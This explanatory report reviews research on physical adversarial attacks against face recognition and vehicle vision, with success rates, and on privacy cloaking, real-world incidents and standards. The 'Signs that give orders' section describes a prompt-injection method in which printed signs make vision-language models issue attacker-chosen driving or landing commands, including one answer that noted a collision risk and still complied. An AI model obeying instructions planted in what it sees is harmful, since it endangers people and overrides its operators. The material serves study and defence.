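Before matching, a detector finds the face, and software aligns the picture and shrinks it (to 112 by 112 pixels for ArcFace). Some systems also score the picture's quality. Many run a live-face check, also called anti-spoofing or presentation attack detection, which is meant to reject printed photographs, screens and masks. It may look for unnatural texture, require the user to blink, or use depth and infrared sensors.

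An impersonator has to pass face detection, the live-face check and the match. If the chances of passing are 99%, 90% and 50%, and the three are independent, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. A dodger needs to fail only one stage to go unrecognised, although a camera that finds no face may alert a guard.

Most experiments skip some of these stages. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) collects 40 papers. It cites 26 works in which researchers photographed people in a laboratory and passed the pictures to a model or an online service, and only four works that tested complete phones or apps.

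### Eyeglass frames

The best-known early experiment attacked a classifier with fixed labels. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), printed patterned eyeglass frames and wore them in front of a camera. They had the weights of the networks they attacked and solved

minimise Σ L(x + δ, t) + κ₁TV(δ) + κ₂NPS(δ)

The sum runs over several photographs of the wearer, t is the person to impersonate, and δ can change only the pixels on the frames. The other two terms are the smoothness and printability penalties described earlier, weighted by κ₁ and κ₂. To dodge recognition, the attacker instead raises the loss for the wearer's true name.

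Three of the paper's authors wore the frames. They dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. They were much less consistent at impersonating randomly chosen targets. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man 88% of the time, but a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time.

One of the two networks built for these tests could recognize ten people and the other 143. If a classifier must choose one of ten names, any disturbance that makes it choose a wrong one counts as a dodge. A system with a threshold can also reject a face as unknown, which makes impersonation harder. Komkov and Petiushko also point out that the lighting, background and angle of the face stayed the same throughout.

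Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because they don't look suspicious. The wearer can also plausibly deny an attack, since face recognition sometimes fails by accident. Later researchers put patterns on many other things people wear, including medical masks and bandages, according to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026).

### A sticker on a hat

AdvHat attacked an embedding network, ArcFace, directly. Komkov and Petiushko had the network's weights and printed a rectangular sticker for the front of a hat. They designed the sticker to minimise the sum of a smoothness penalty and the similarity to the wearer's reference photograph, and used expectation over transformation to allow for small variations in how the sticker bends, tilts and sits on the face image.

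Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, each with a personal sticker. In most cases, the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 compared with wearing the same hat without it. The similarity stayed above 0.2 for only one person, so at least nine of the ten would have escaped recognition even at the most lenient threshold, 0.328. The drop was less than 0.5 for two children under ten, who had started with lower similarities.

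The experiment covered only dodging and did not include a commercial system or a live-face check. Komkov and Petiushko noticed that the stickers seemed to show raised eyebrows, and suggested that the search draws an important facial feature on the sticker because it can't change anything else.

### Printed meshes against phones and door systems

A depth sensor can detect that a sticker is flat, and printed ink may look nothing like skin in infrared. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore optimised the shape of an object as well as its colours. They 3D-printed a piece that covers part of the face and follows its contours, so that a live-face check would measure realistic depth.

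The obvious method is to compute a gradient for the position and colour of every point on the surface. There are thousands of points, and the search tends to produce jagged shapes that fool only the surrogate. Yang and colleagues instead used a statistical model of human faces:

shape = average shape + B₁a + B₂b

colour = average colour + B₃c

The matrices B₁, B₂ and B₃ describe how real faces vary in identity, expression and colouring. The attack changes only the coefficients a, b and c, which have 80, 64 and 80 entries, so the result always looks like part of a plausible face. At each step, the attack renders the piece onto a photograph of the attacker, computes the similarity with the victim's photograph, and backpropagates through the renderer to the 224 coefficients.

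This restriction improved transfer. In digital tests on 400 pairs of people, with ArcFace as the surrogate and a piece covering the eyes and nose, a flat pattern fooled one commercial service for 36% of pairs. Moving the surface points directly fooled it for 75%, and changing the coefficients fooled it for 87%.

The starting point of the search mattered even more. With another surrogate, the commercial service accepted 84.75% of pairs when the search began from the victim's face and 41.50% when it began from the attacker's. Part of the success may therefore come from wearing something that resembles the victim, as an ordinary mask does. The main physical results compare the attacker with and without the optimised piece, but not with a plain copy of the same part of the victim's face, so they can't separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the resemblance.

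For the physical tests, Yang and colleagues printed pieces for 50 pairs of attacker and victim. On three commercial recognition services, the average similarity score rose from between 8 and 24 out of 100 to between 75 and 84. Four commercial live-face services accepted 41 to 48 of the 50. The complete devices were two phones and two access-control systems, all with several sensors:

| Device | Pairs accepted | 95% range for the true rate |
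|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 of 50 | 32–61% |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

These are the most serious results in this section, because the attackers got through the whole process on products they knew nothing about. The results are also hard to generalise, because Yang and colleagues kept the manufacturers secret and did not say which devices were phones, so nobody can check whether newer versions behave differently. The ranges for three of the devices are too wide to rank them.

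### Dodging with no gradient

An attacker can also search for a pattern using only similarity scores. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a grey forehead patch called GaP (Gaussian Patch). They start with a blank patch, try 32 random blurred spots, keep the one that lowers ArcFace's similarity score most, and repeat. The search takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries and restarts occasionally to escape poor solutions.

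Limiting the search to symmetrical patches without colour made the attack stronger, probably because trial and error covers a small space much better than a large one. This standard patch dodged ArcFace for 80.7% of photograph pairs in a digital test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs of well-known people. Allowing colour reduced this to 70.1%, and dropping the symmetry reduced it to 65.4%.

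Kaznacheev and colleagues also tried two simpler coverings on the same photographs:

| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The patch was clearly necessary to dodge ArcFace. But FaceNet, an older network that wasn't used in the search, failed to recognise most people when someone else's forehead covered their own. Much of the apparently strong transfer is therefore due to FaceNet's general weakness to covered foreheads.

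In the physical test, ten people wearing the patch walked towards a camera in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. No comparable figures exist for people filmed in a plain patch. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test commercial systems or vision transformers, and say a human observer would probably notice the patch.

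### A phone screen against a commercial camera

*From Pixels to Reality* tests DiPA, an attack that shows an adversarial pattern on a phone the user holds near the mouth. The researchers searched for patterns using an ensemble of three public networks, and the target was one commercial face recognition camera whose model they did not have. Five volunteers each tried five patterns per method, five times per pattern, for a total of 125 trials per method.

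DiPA, shown on a screen, made the camera give a wrong identity in 48% of trials, and in 56% with a smoothness penalty. Three earlier attacks shown on the same screen succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The improvement from the smoothness penalty could be due to chance, especially since the 125 trials came from only five people.

The camera still detected a face, so the attack affected recognition but not detection. The researchers report that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not have this effect, though they give no rates for those controls. They did not test the manufacturer's defences or any other camera.

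### Face paint on twenty people

A larger test gave much weaker results. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for stripes or chevrons that anyone could paint on their face in five to ten minutes. Each pattern has only a few settings, for width, angle and colours. They used gradient descent to adjust these settings so that a single pattern, used on every face, would lower the similarity between photographs of the same person.

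They photographed 20 people in five poses and at two distances, with no paint, a random pattern and two optimised patterns, for a total of 1,120 pictures. Ten public networks then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. These are their accuracies with the most effective pattern:

| Networks | No paint | Random pattern | Optimised chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two FaceNets | 99–100% | 90–91% | 49–55% |
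| Two trained on synthetic faces | 99% | 90–91% | 68–79% |
| Three other convolutional networks | 99–100% | 96–99% | 80–97% |
| Three transformers | 100% | 97–99% | 91–94% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

About a quarter of the average drop came from having paint on the face at all, since the random pattern alone accounted for 4.6 of the 19.3 points. The transformers still recognised people more than nine times in ten.

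Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the patterns to existing photographs. With the same chevrons, average accuracy was 26.2% on the generated pictures, compared with 80.2% on real faces. The simulation ranked the patterns correctly, so it may help in choosing a design, but it was a poor predictor of how well the design would work.

The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and all taken on the same day for each person, which makes recognition hard to dodge. Results may differ when a blurred street picture is compared with photographs of millions of people. Several participants said that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think this is because phones use strict thresholds, but they did not measure it.

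### A real photograph under coloured light

The attacks described so far put a pattern on a living person so that the system matches them to someone else or to nobody. An attacker can also hold up a picture of the victim, which already matches their identity but has to pass as a living face. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this by shining coloured light on printed photographs, an attack they call AdvColor.

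The search has only three variables, the strengths of red, green and blue, and needs only the live-face check's yes-or-no result. It averages over simulated changes in brightness, angle and glare, and favours colours that keep the picture's quality score high. Against the research model, plain prints passed the live-face check 7% of the time. Under coloured light, in the best conditions, 96% passed that check and 88% passed the whole sequence of live-face check, quality score and match.

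The attack worked much less often on commercial models. Cao and colleagues took 500 photographs under light of randomly chosen colours and tested them on two unnamed companies' live-face models, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. They had not tuned the colours to those models, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. They give no acceptance rate for plain prints on the same models, so the light may have contributed little. They also did not test either company's complete system, which may reject a picture for other reasons, such as a visible paper edge.

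### A reflection of another face

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) use a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A sheet of glass between the camera and the attacker reflects the target's face from a screen, and the camera records a blend of the two faces. The attack requires no optimisation or access to the model.

They tested 100 identities and 8,482 video frames, but no living people. The attacker's face was itself a photograph on a laptop screen. The table shows the share of frames that each public network accepted as the projected target or as an uninvolved third person, at two thresholds:

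| Network | Target, 5% false matches | Third person, 5% | Target, 1% false matches | Third person, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka's headline figure is a 32.75% acceptance rate for ArcFace, but most of those matches are to the third person, which would not help an attacker unlock a particular phone. That figure also uses a threshold with a 5% false match rate, which accepts about one stranger in twenty without any attack. The results at the 1% threshold are better evidence. There, buffalo_l and AdaFace accepted the target well over 1% of the time, although even that threshold is lenient for a phone lock.

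The results for live-face checks are weaker still. Three detectors accepted about 80% to 96% of attack frames as live, but they had already accepted 90% to 95% of the laptop pictures with no reflection, which a working detector should have rejected because they showed a screen. Two of the three became slightly better at rejecting pictures once the reflection appeared. Fitzsimmons and Czajka expect the same conclusions to hold for living people, but this experiment can't establish that. It also included no sensor that measures depth directly.

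### Does it matter if people can see the attack?

Many door systems run unattended, so nobody may be there to notice even an obvious attack, such as a purple-lit photograph or a patch across the forehead. Cao and colleagues therefore asked people working in industry which attacks worried them, and compared changes whose size is limited by a norm with visible ones such as patches, coloured light and altered textures.

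Of the respondents, 78% thought the visible kinds were more harmful and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. They rated norm-limited changes, which are the least visible, as the least harmful. When judging a threat, they cared most about whether the attack needed only cheap equipment, was easy to use and could produce many examples quickly. Half said customers had already reported problems with attacks of this kind.

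The survey is small and has some weaknesses. The text gives 40 respondents, but the table of their ages and jobs adds up to 50, which fits the percentages better. Cao and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most described themselves as algorithm or testing engineers. The respondents judged the attacks from examples, descriptions and published success rates, including those of the survey's own attack. Their main point is still convincing for unattended systems, because an attacker who can hold up a photograph has no reason to compute a perturbation that stays within 8/255.

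### Cloaking photographs for privacy

Many people have good reasons to avoid face recognition, and the same mathematics can help them. Companies have built face search engines from photographs that people posted online. A cloaking tool slightly alters a person's photographs before they post them, so that anyone who collects the photographs stores misleading embeddings.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues released the best-known tool, Fawkes, in 2020. It moves the embedding of each photograph towards that of a different person, while limiting the visible change. In the earlier example, suppose cloaking moves Alice's stored embedding from (1, 0, 0) to (0.28, 0.96, 0), close to Bob's. A street camera later takes an ordinary photograph of her, with the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its similarity to the stored embedding is only 0.22, so the search misses her without her having to wear anything special.

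Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection, and complete protection against the commercial services they tested. Protection fell to about 80% when the company also had some uncloaked photographs. This seriously limits the method in practice, because friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too. LowKey, a 2021 successor, reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1% in its designers' tests.

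*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) explains why such figures may not last. In tests of a defence, the attacker usually acts last and can adapt to it. With cloaking, the attacker is the person posting the photograph, who has to act first. Once someone has copied the picture, its perturbation is fixed and has to fool every network built later.

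The company can respond in two ways. It can download the cloaking tool, cloak photographs of people whose identities it knows, and train a network to recognise those people anyway, a form of adversarial training. Or it can wait for a better network. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that both approaches worked against Fawkes and LowKey. An improved cloak can protect new photographs, but not those a company has already collected.

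Cloaking can still make recognition take more effort for a while, and it may be enough protection against a company that doesn't adapt. But users can't tell when the protection has stopped working, and they may post more photographs because they trust it.

Face paint also works in photographs that strangers take. But anyone who keeps the footage can still search it again with a newer network, and the paint already mostly failed against the transformers in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' test. The researchers present face paint as a way to make mass surveillance harder, and say that covering the face is simpler and gives stronger anonymity.

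## What real attackers do and what safety rules require

Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars and face recognition systems described so far. People in the field disagree about how much someone building a defence should care whether criminals would bother with such attacks.

### An attacker who follows no rules

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most research on defences assumes an unrealistic attacker. In the standard test, the attacker gets a random test picture and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by a norm. Real attackers can often choose their own starting picture and change it as much as they like. The team included Ian Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had helped start this line of research.

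The limits on a real attacker depend on the task. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture without bothering viewers. Someone walking past a guarded camera has to look like an ordinary person, but not like anyone in particular. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that could be attacked only with an input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

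Their best-known example is the stop sign, which an attacker can cover with a bag or knock down. Either method defeats every classifier from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. At a guarded door, patterned glasses fool the camera, but a good prosthetic disguise also fools the guard.

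This is a strong argument against treating 8/255 as a security limit, and the engineers in Cao and colleagues' survey also rated norm-limited changes the least harmful. The argument is weaker against visible patches, which never depended on a small norm. Knocking a sign down is also an imperfect substitute for a sticker, because it endangers human drivers too and somebody will probably report it, whereas people can still read a sign with a few stickers. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may last longer and be easier to deny.

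### Do attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied what criminals actually do, using data from a security company's phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to spot fake login pages. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the most targeted brands. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

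The criminals used simple tricks, sometimes more than one per page. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these tricks requires a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain how the criminals made any particular page.

The sample is also limited to pages the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never have reached the people checking uncertain cases. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent.

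Apruzzese and colleagues also question how researchers measure the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries but finished on day 42. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Query counts leave out most of this work. Queries can also be hard to make. Facebook's spam defences block automated activity before most content reaches a classifier, and a blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible.

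Grosse (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the six most studied types of attack could all apply to real systems, but that researchers often assume attackers have more information than real ones would.

### When robust training is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the dispute into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes errors at the same rate on attacks as on normal inputs. The two models then cost the same when

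cₐ p (A − z) = cₙ (1 − p) z

The left side is the damage that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the damage from its extra mistakes on normal inputs. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to z = pA. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of inputs, robustness is worth having only if it lowers accuracy on normal inputs by less than 0.95 percentage points.

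Bunzel's average accuracy loss for CIFAR-10 under L∞ was 7.6 points. With that loss, about 8% of all inputs would have to be attacks for the defense to be worthwhile. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, one attack in about 1,150 inputs is enough. Whether the defense is worthwhile for a car therefore depends on the attack rate and the harm a crash does, and nobody knows either well. The formula also leaves out the cost of training and treats the attack rate as fixed, although criminals may attack more often once they find a weakness.

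Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet, and rate white-box evasion as impractical against an average company. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products. They also recommend robust methods for models that customers hold and can take apart, which includes models in phones and cars.

### Why defenders assume the worst

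Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, because secrets leak. Tencent's researchers got into a Tesla's driving computer. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all. Raff and colleagues describe a badly configured web service that let anyone obtain the code and training data of a face recognition service.

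Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence also has to survive attacks that don't exist yet. A company that tested only against attacks criminals had already used would have had no reason to drop defensive distillation.

Worst-case tests can find faults that matter even when there is no attacker, such as the depth errors described below. But they don't measure how often a fault will occur, and they cover only changes within the budget. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it's unclear how the standard test applies to vision systems in use.

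The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Defenders need gradient-based attacks to test whether a defence works, even if no criminal ever uses one. But a model's accuracy under these attacks is a poor guide to how likely a crime is or which method a criminal would choose.

### The search for a real case

Researchers searching incident databases have found no confirmed crime in which someone used an optimised perturbation against a car or face recognition system.

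In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they said, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

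In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases in November 2023 for real events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Only six incidents met all the conditions. Four involved chatbots or social media filters, one was malicious code in a software library, and one was a fraud against a face check in China. None involved a car or an optimised perturbation. Another 27 met the conditions in part, including some attacks on autonomous vehicles, but most were demonstrations by people who meant no harm.

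In these databases, demonstrations are easy to mistake for crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes a physical attack that made a commercial service misidentify a face. A team from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, carried out the attack, and the database labels the case an exercise.

These searches covered databases but not court files or police reports, and companies may hide incidents to protect their reputations. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al.) collected only 32 AI security incidents of any kind, often with too little detail to establish the attacker's motive. If a sticker made a car miss a sign, the failure might also look like an ordinary software error. The lack of cases is fairly good evidence that such crimes are not common, but it can't rule them out, especially since 2023.

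### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving and drone systems use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text as output. These models can read, so an attacker can try simply writing them an instruction.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) searches for signs that make such a model give a chosen command. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, but must be able to query the model and know the standing instructions the system gives it. First, a language model proposes short phrases, then proposes more based on which ones worked. A second search tries combinations of phrases and colours, keeps the best and samples more like them.

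They tested three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone to land on, choosing a car's next action, and finding a particular police car from the air. The driving pictures came from a public collection, and the other two sets came from simulators. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures that the search had not used:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
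|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL, a smaller public model, often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so the attack raised its rate of wrong answers in the driving task by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was easier to fool, perhaps because it is better at reading text.

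The wording of the signs mattered more than their colours, but both helped. In the landing task, on the pictures used in the search, GPT-4o obeyed plain black-and-white signs 25.5% of the time and signs with optimised colours 72.8% of the time. Burbano and colleagues also used the gradients of a model whose weights they could access, but report no significant gain from doing so.

In simulations of a complete flight, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera on a small robot car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o output the command to drive on in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. One answer mentioned the risk of a collision but still followed the sign.

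GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models. Nobody in this study tested a commercial car, and a car with a separate emergency brake might not carry out the order. Cars can't ignore all written instructions, because they have to obey a road worker holding a sign.

### Stripes that change the distance

A stereo camera judges distance by comparing two pictures taken a short way apart. If an object appears d pixels further to one side in one picture than in the other, its distance is

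Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. The software finds d by matching small areas of the two pictures. On a pattern that repeats every s pixels, shifts of d, d + s and d − s all match about equally well.

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sit 0.3 metres apart, an obstacle 7 metres away shifts by about 43 pixels between their images. If stripes repeat every 20 pixels, the software may instead calculate a shift of 63 pixels, which puts the obstacle at 4.8 metres and can make a car brake for no reason. It may also calculate 23 pixels, which puts the obstacle at 13.1 metres and can make the car brake too late.

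The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers tested this weakness on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. A fence with regular stripes can cause the same kind of error by accident, so this is a safety fault even if nobody exploits it. The team also developed defences for the algorithms and the AI models, and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university's account gives no success rates.

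Not every repeated pattern works. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a plain repeated patch on an object 7 metres away gave a distance estimate of 7.1 metres, so an attacker may have to design the pattern with some care. The design still doesn't have to involve gradients. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) builds patches from a few simple features, such as repeated blocks and sharp edges, without optimising individual pixels.

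### Fake video instead of a camera

The fraud in China is the best-documented crime against a face recognition system in these databases. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people got into the Shanghai government's tax system, set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients. They started in 2018 and collected $77 million.

Raff and colleagues say the attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes that imitated the responses of a living person. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* adds that the attackers fed the generated video to the face check through a virtual camera, an app that replaces the phone's real camera feed. The system failed to detect that no living person was in front of the camera. The recognition network didn't need to mistake one face for another, since the video showed the victim's face.

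AVID nevertheless files the case under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE (2023) calls it an adversarial attack. Neither description mentions an optimised perturbation, so counting entries by label would give a misleading total.

The tools for beating face checks are cheap. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023) reports that black-market sellers offered identity documents with good face photographs for $5 a set, and software with video lessons on beating face checks for $300. SecurityBrief UK describes a more recent test in which a team sent deepfake video through a virtual camera to a financial app, and the app authenticated a fictitious person.

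An injected video avoids printing, lighting and camera angles, which cause most of the trouble for adversarial glasses and stickers. It is also the only method compared here that criminals are documented to have profited from. It doesn't work on a street camera whose feed the attacker can't replace, where a disguise or a covered face is simpler.

### What laws and standards ask for

Of the main documents on AI security, vehicle safety and face checks, none requires a test with gradient-based adversarial examples.

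| Document | Status | Adversarial examples | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Voluntary | Named and classified | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | Named | No specific attack test |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Not named | Security measures in general |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | No fixed attack test | General evidence of safety |
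| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Voluntary, used in certification | Covered if shown to the camera | Attack tests, chosen by the tester |

The NIST document gives developers common terms for attacks and defences, and discusses adversarial training and randomized smoothing. It sets no pass mark.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. It lists inputs designed to cause mistakes among the threats. Developers must take measures against these "where appropriate", which leaves them to decide how to test. The 2024 Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as identifying people at a distance, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so developers should check the amended text for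 the dates in force.

Article 15 has limited scope. The high-risk category for remote face identification excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone lock. The article doesn't apply directly to cars either, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

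UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks, protect the vehicle and test whether the protection works. The regulation's list of threats mostly concerns hacked servers, communications and software, but it also includes interference with sensors, and manufacturers must consider relevant risks that are not on the list. An approval authority could therefore ask about adversarial signs, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

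ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must argue, with evidence, that errors by an AI component won't create an unreasonable risk. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under a separate vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the only one of the five built around attack tests. Testers present photographs, masks or other objects to the camera and record how often the live-face check accepts them as genuine. They report each type of object separately because an average can hide a weakness. A system that accepts 8 of 100 masks and none of 100 photographs has error rates of 8% and 0%, but an average of 4%. The standard sets no pass mark, so certification schemes choose their own.

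Adversarial glasses or a printed sticker would count as attack objects under this standard, but a tester doesn't have to include them. Injected video is outside its scope because it bypasses the camera. A separate European specification from 2024, CEN/TS 18099, covers tests for injection attacks.
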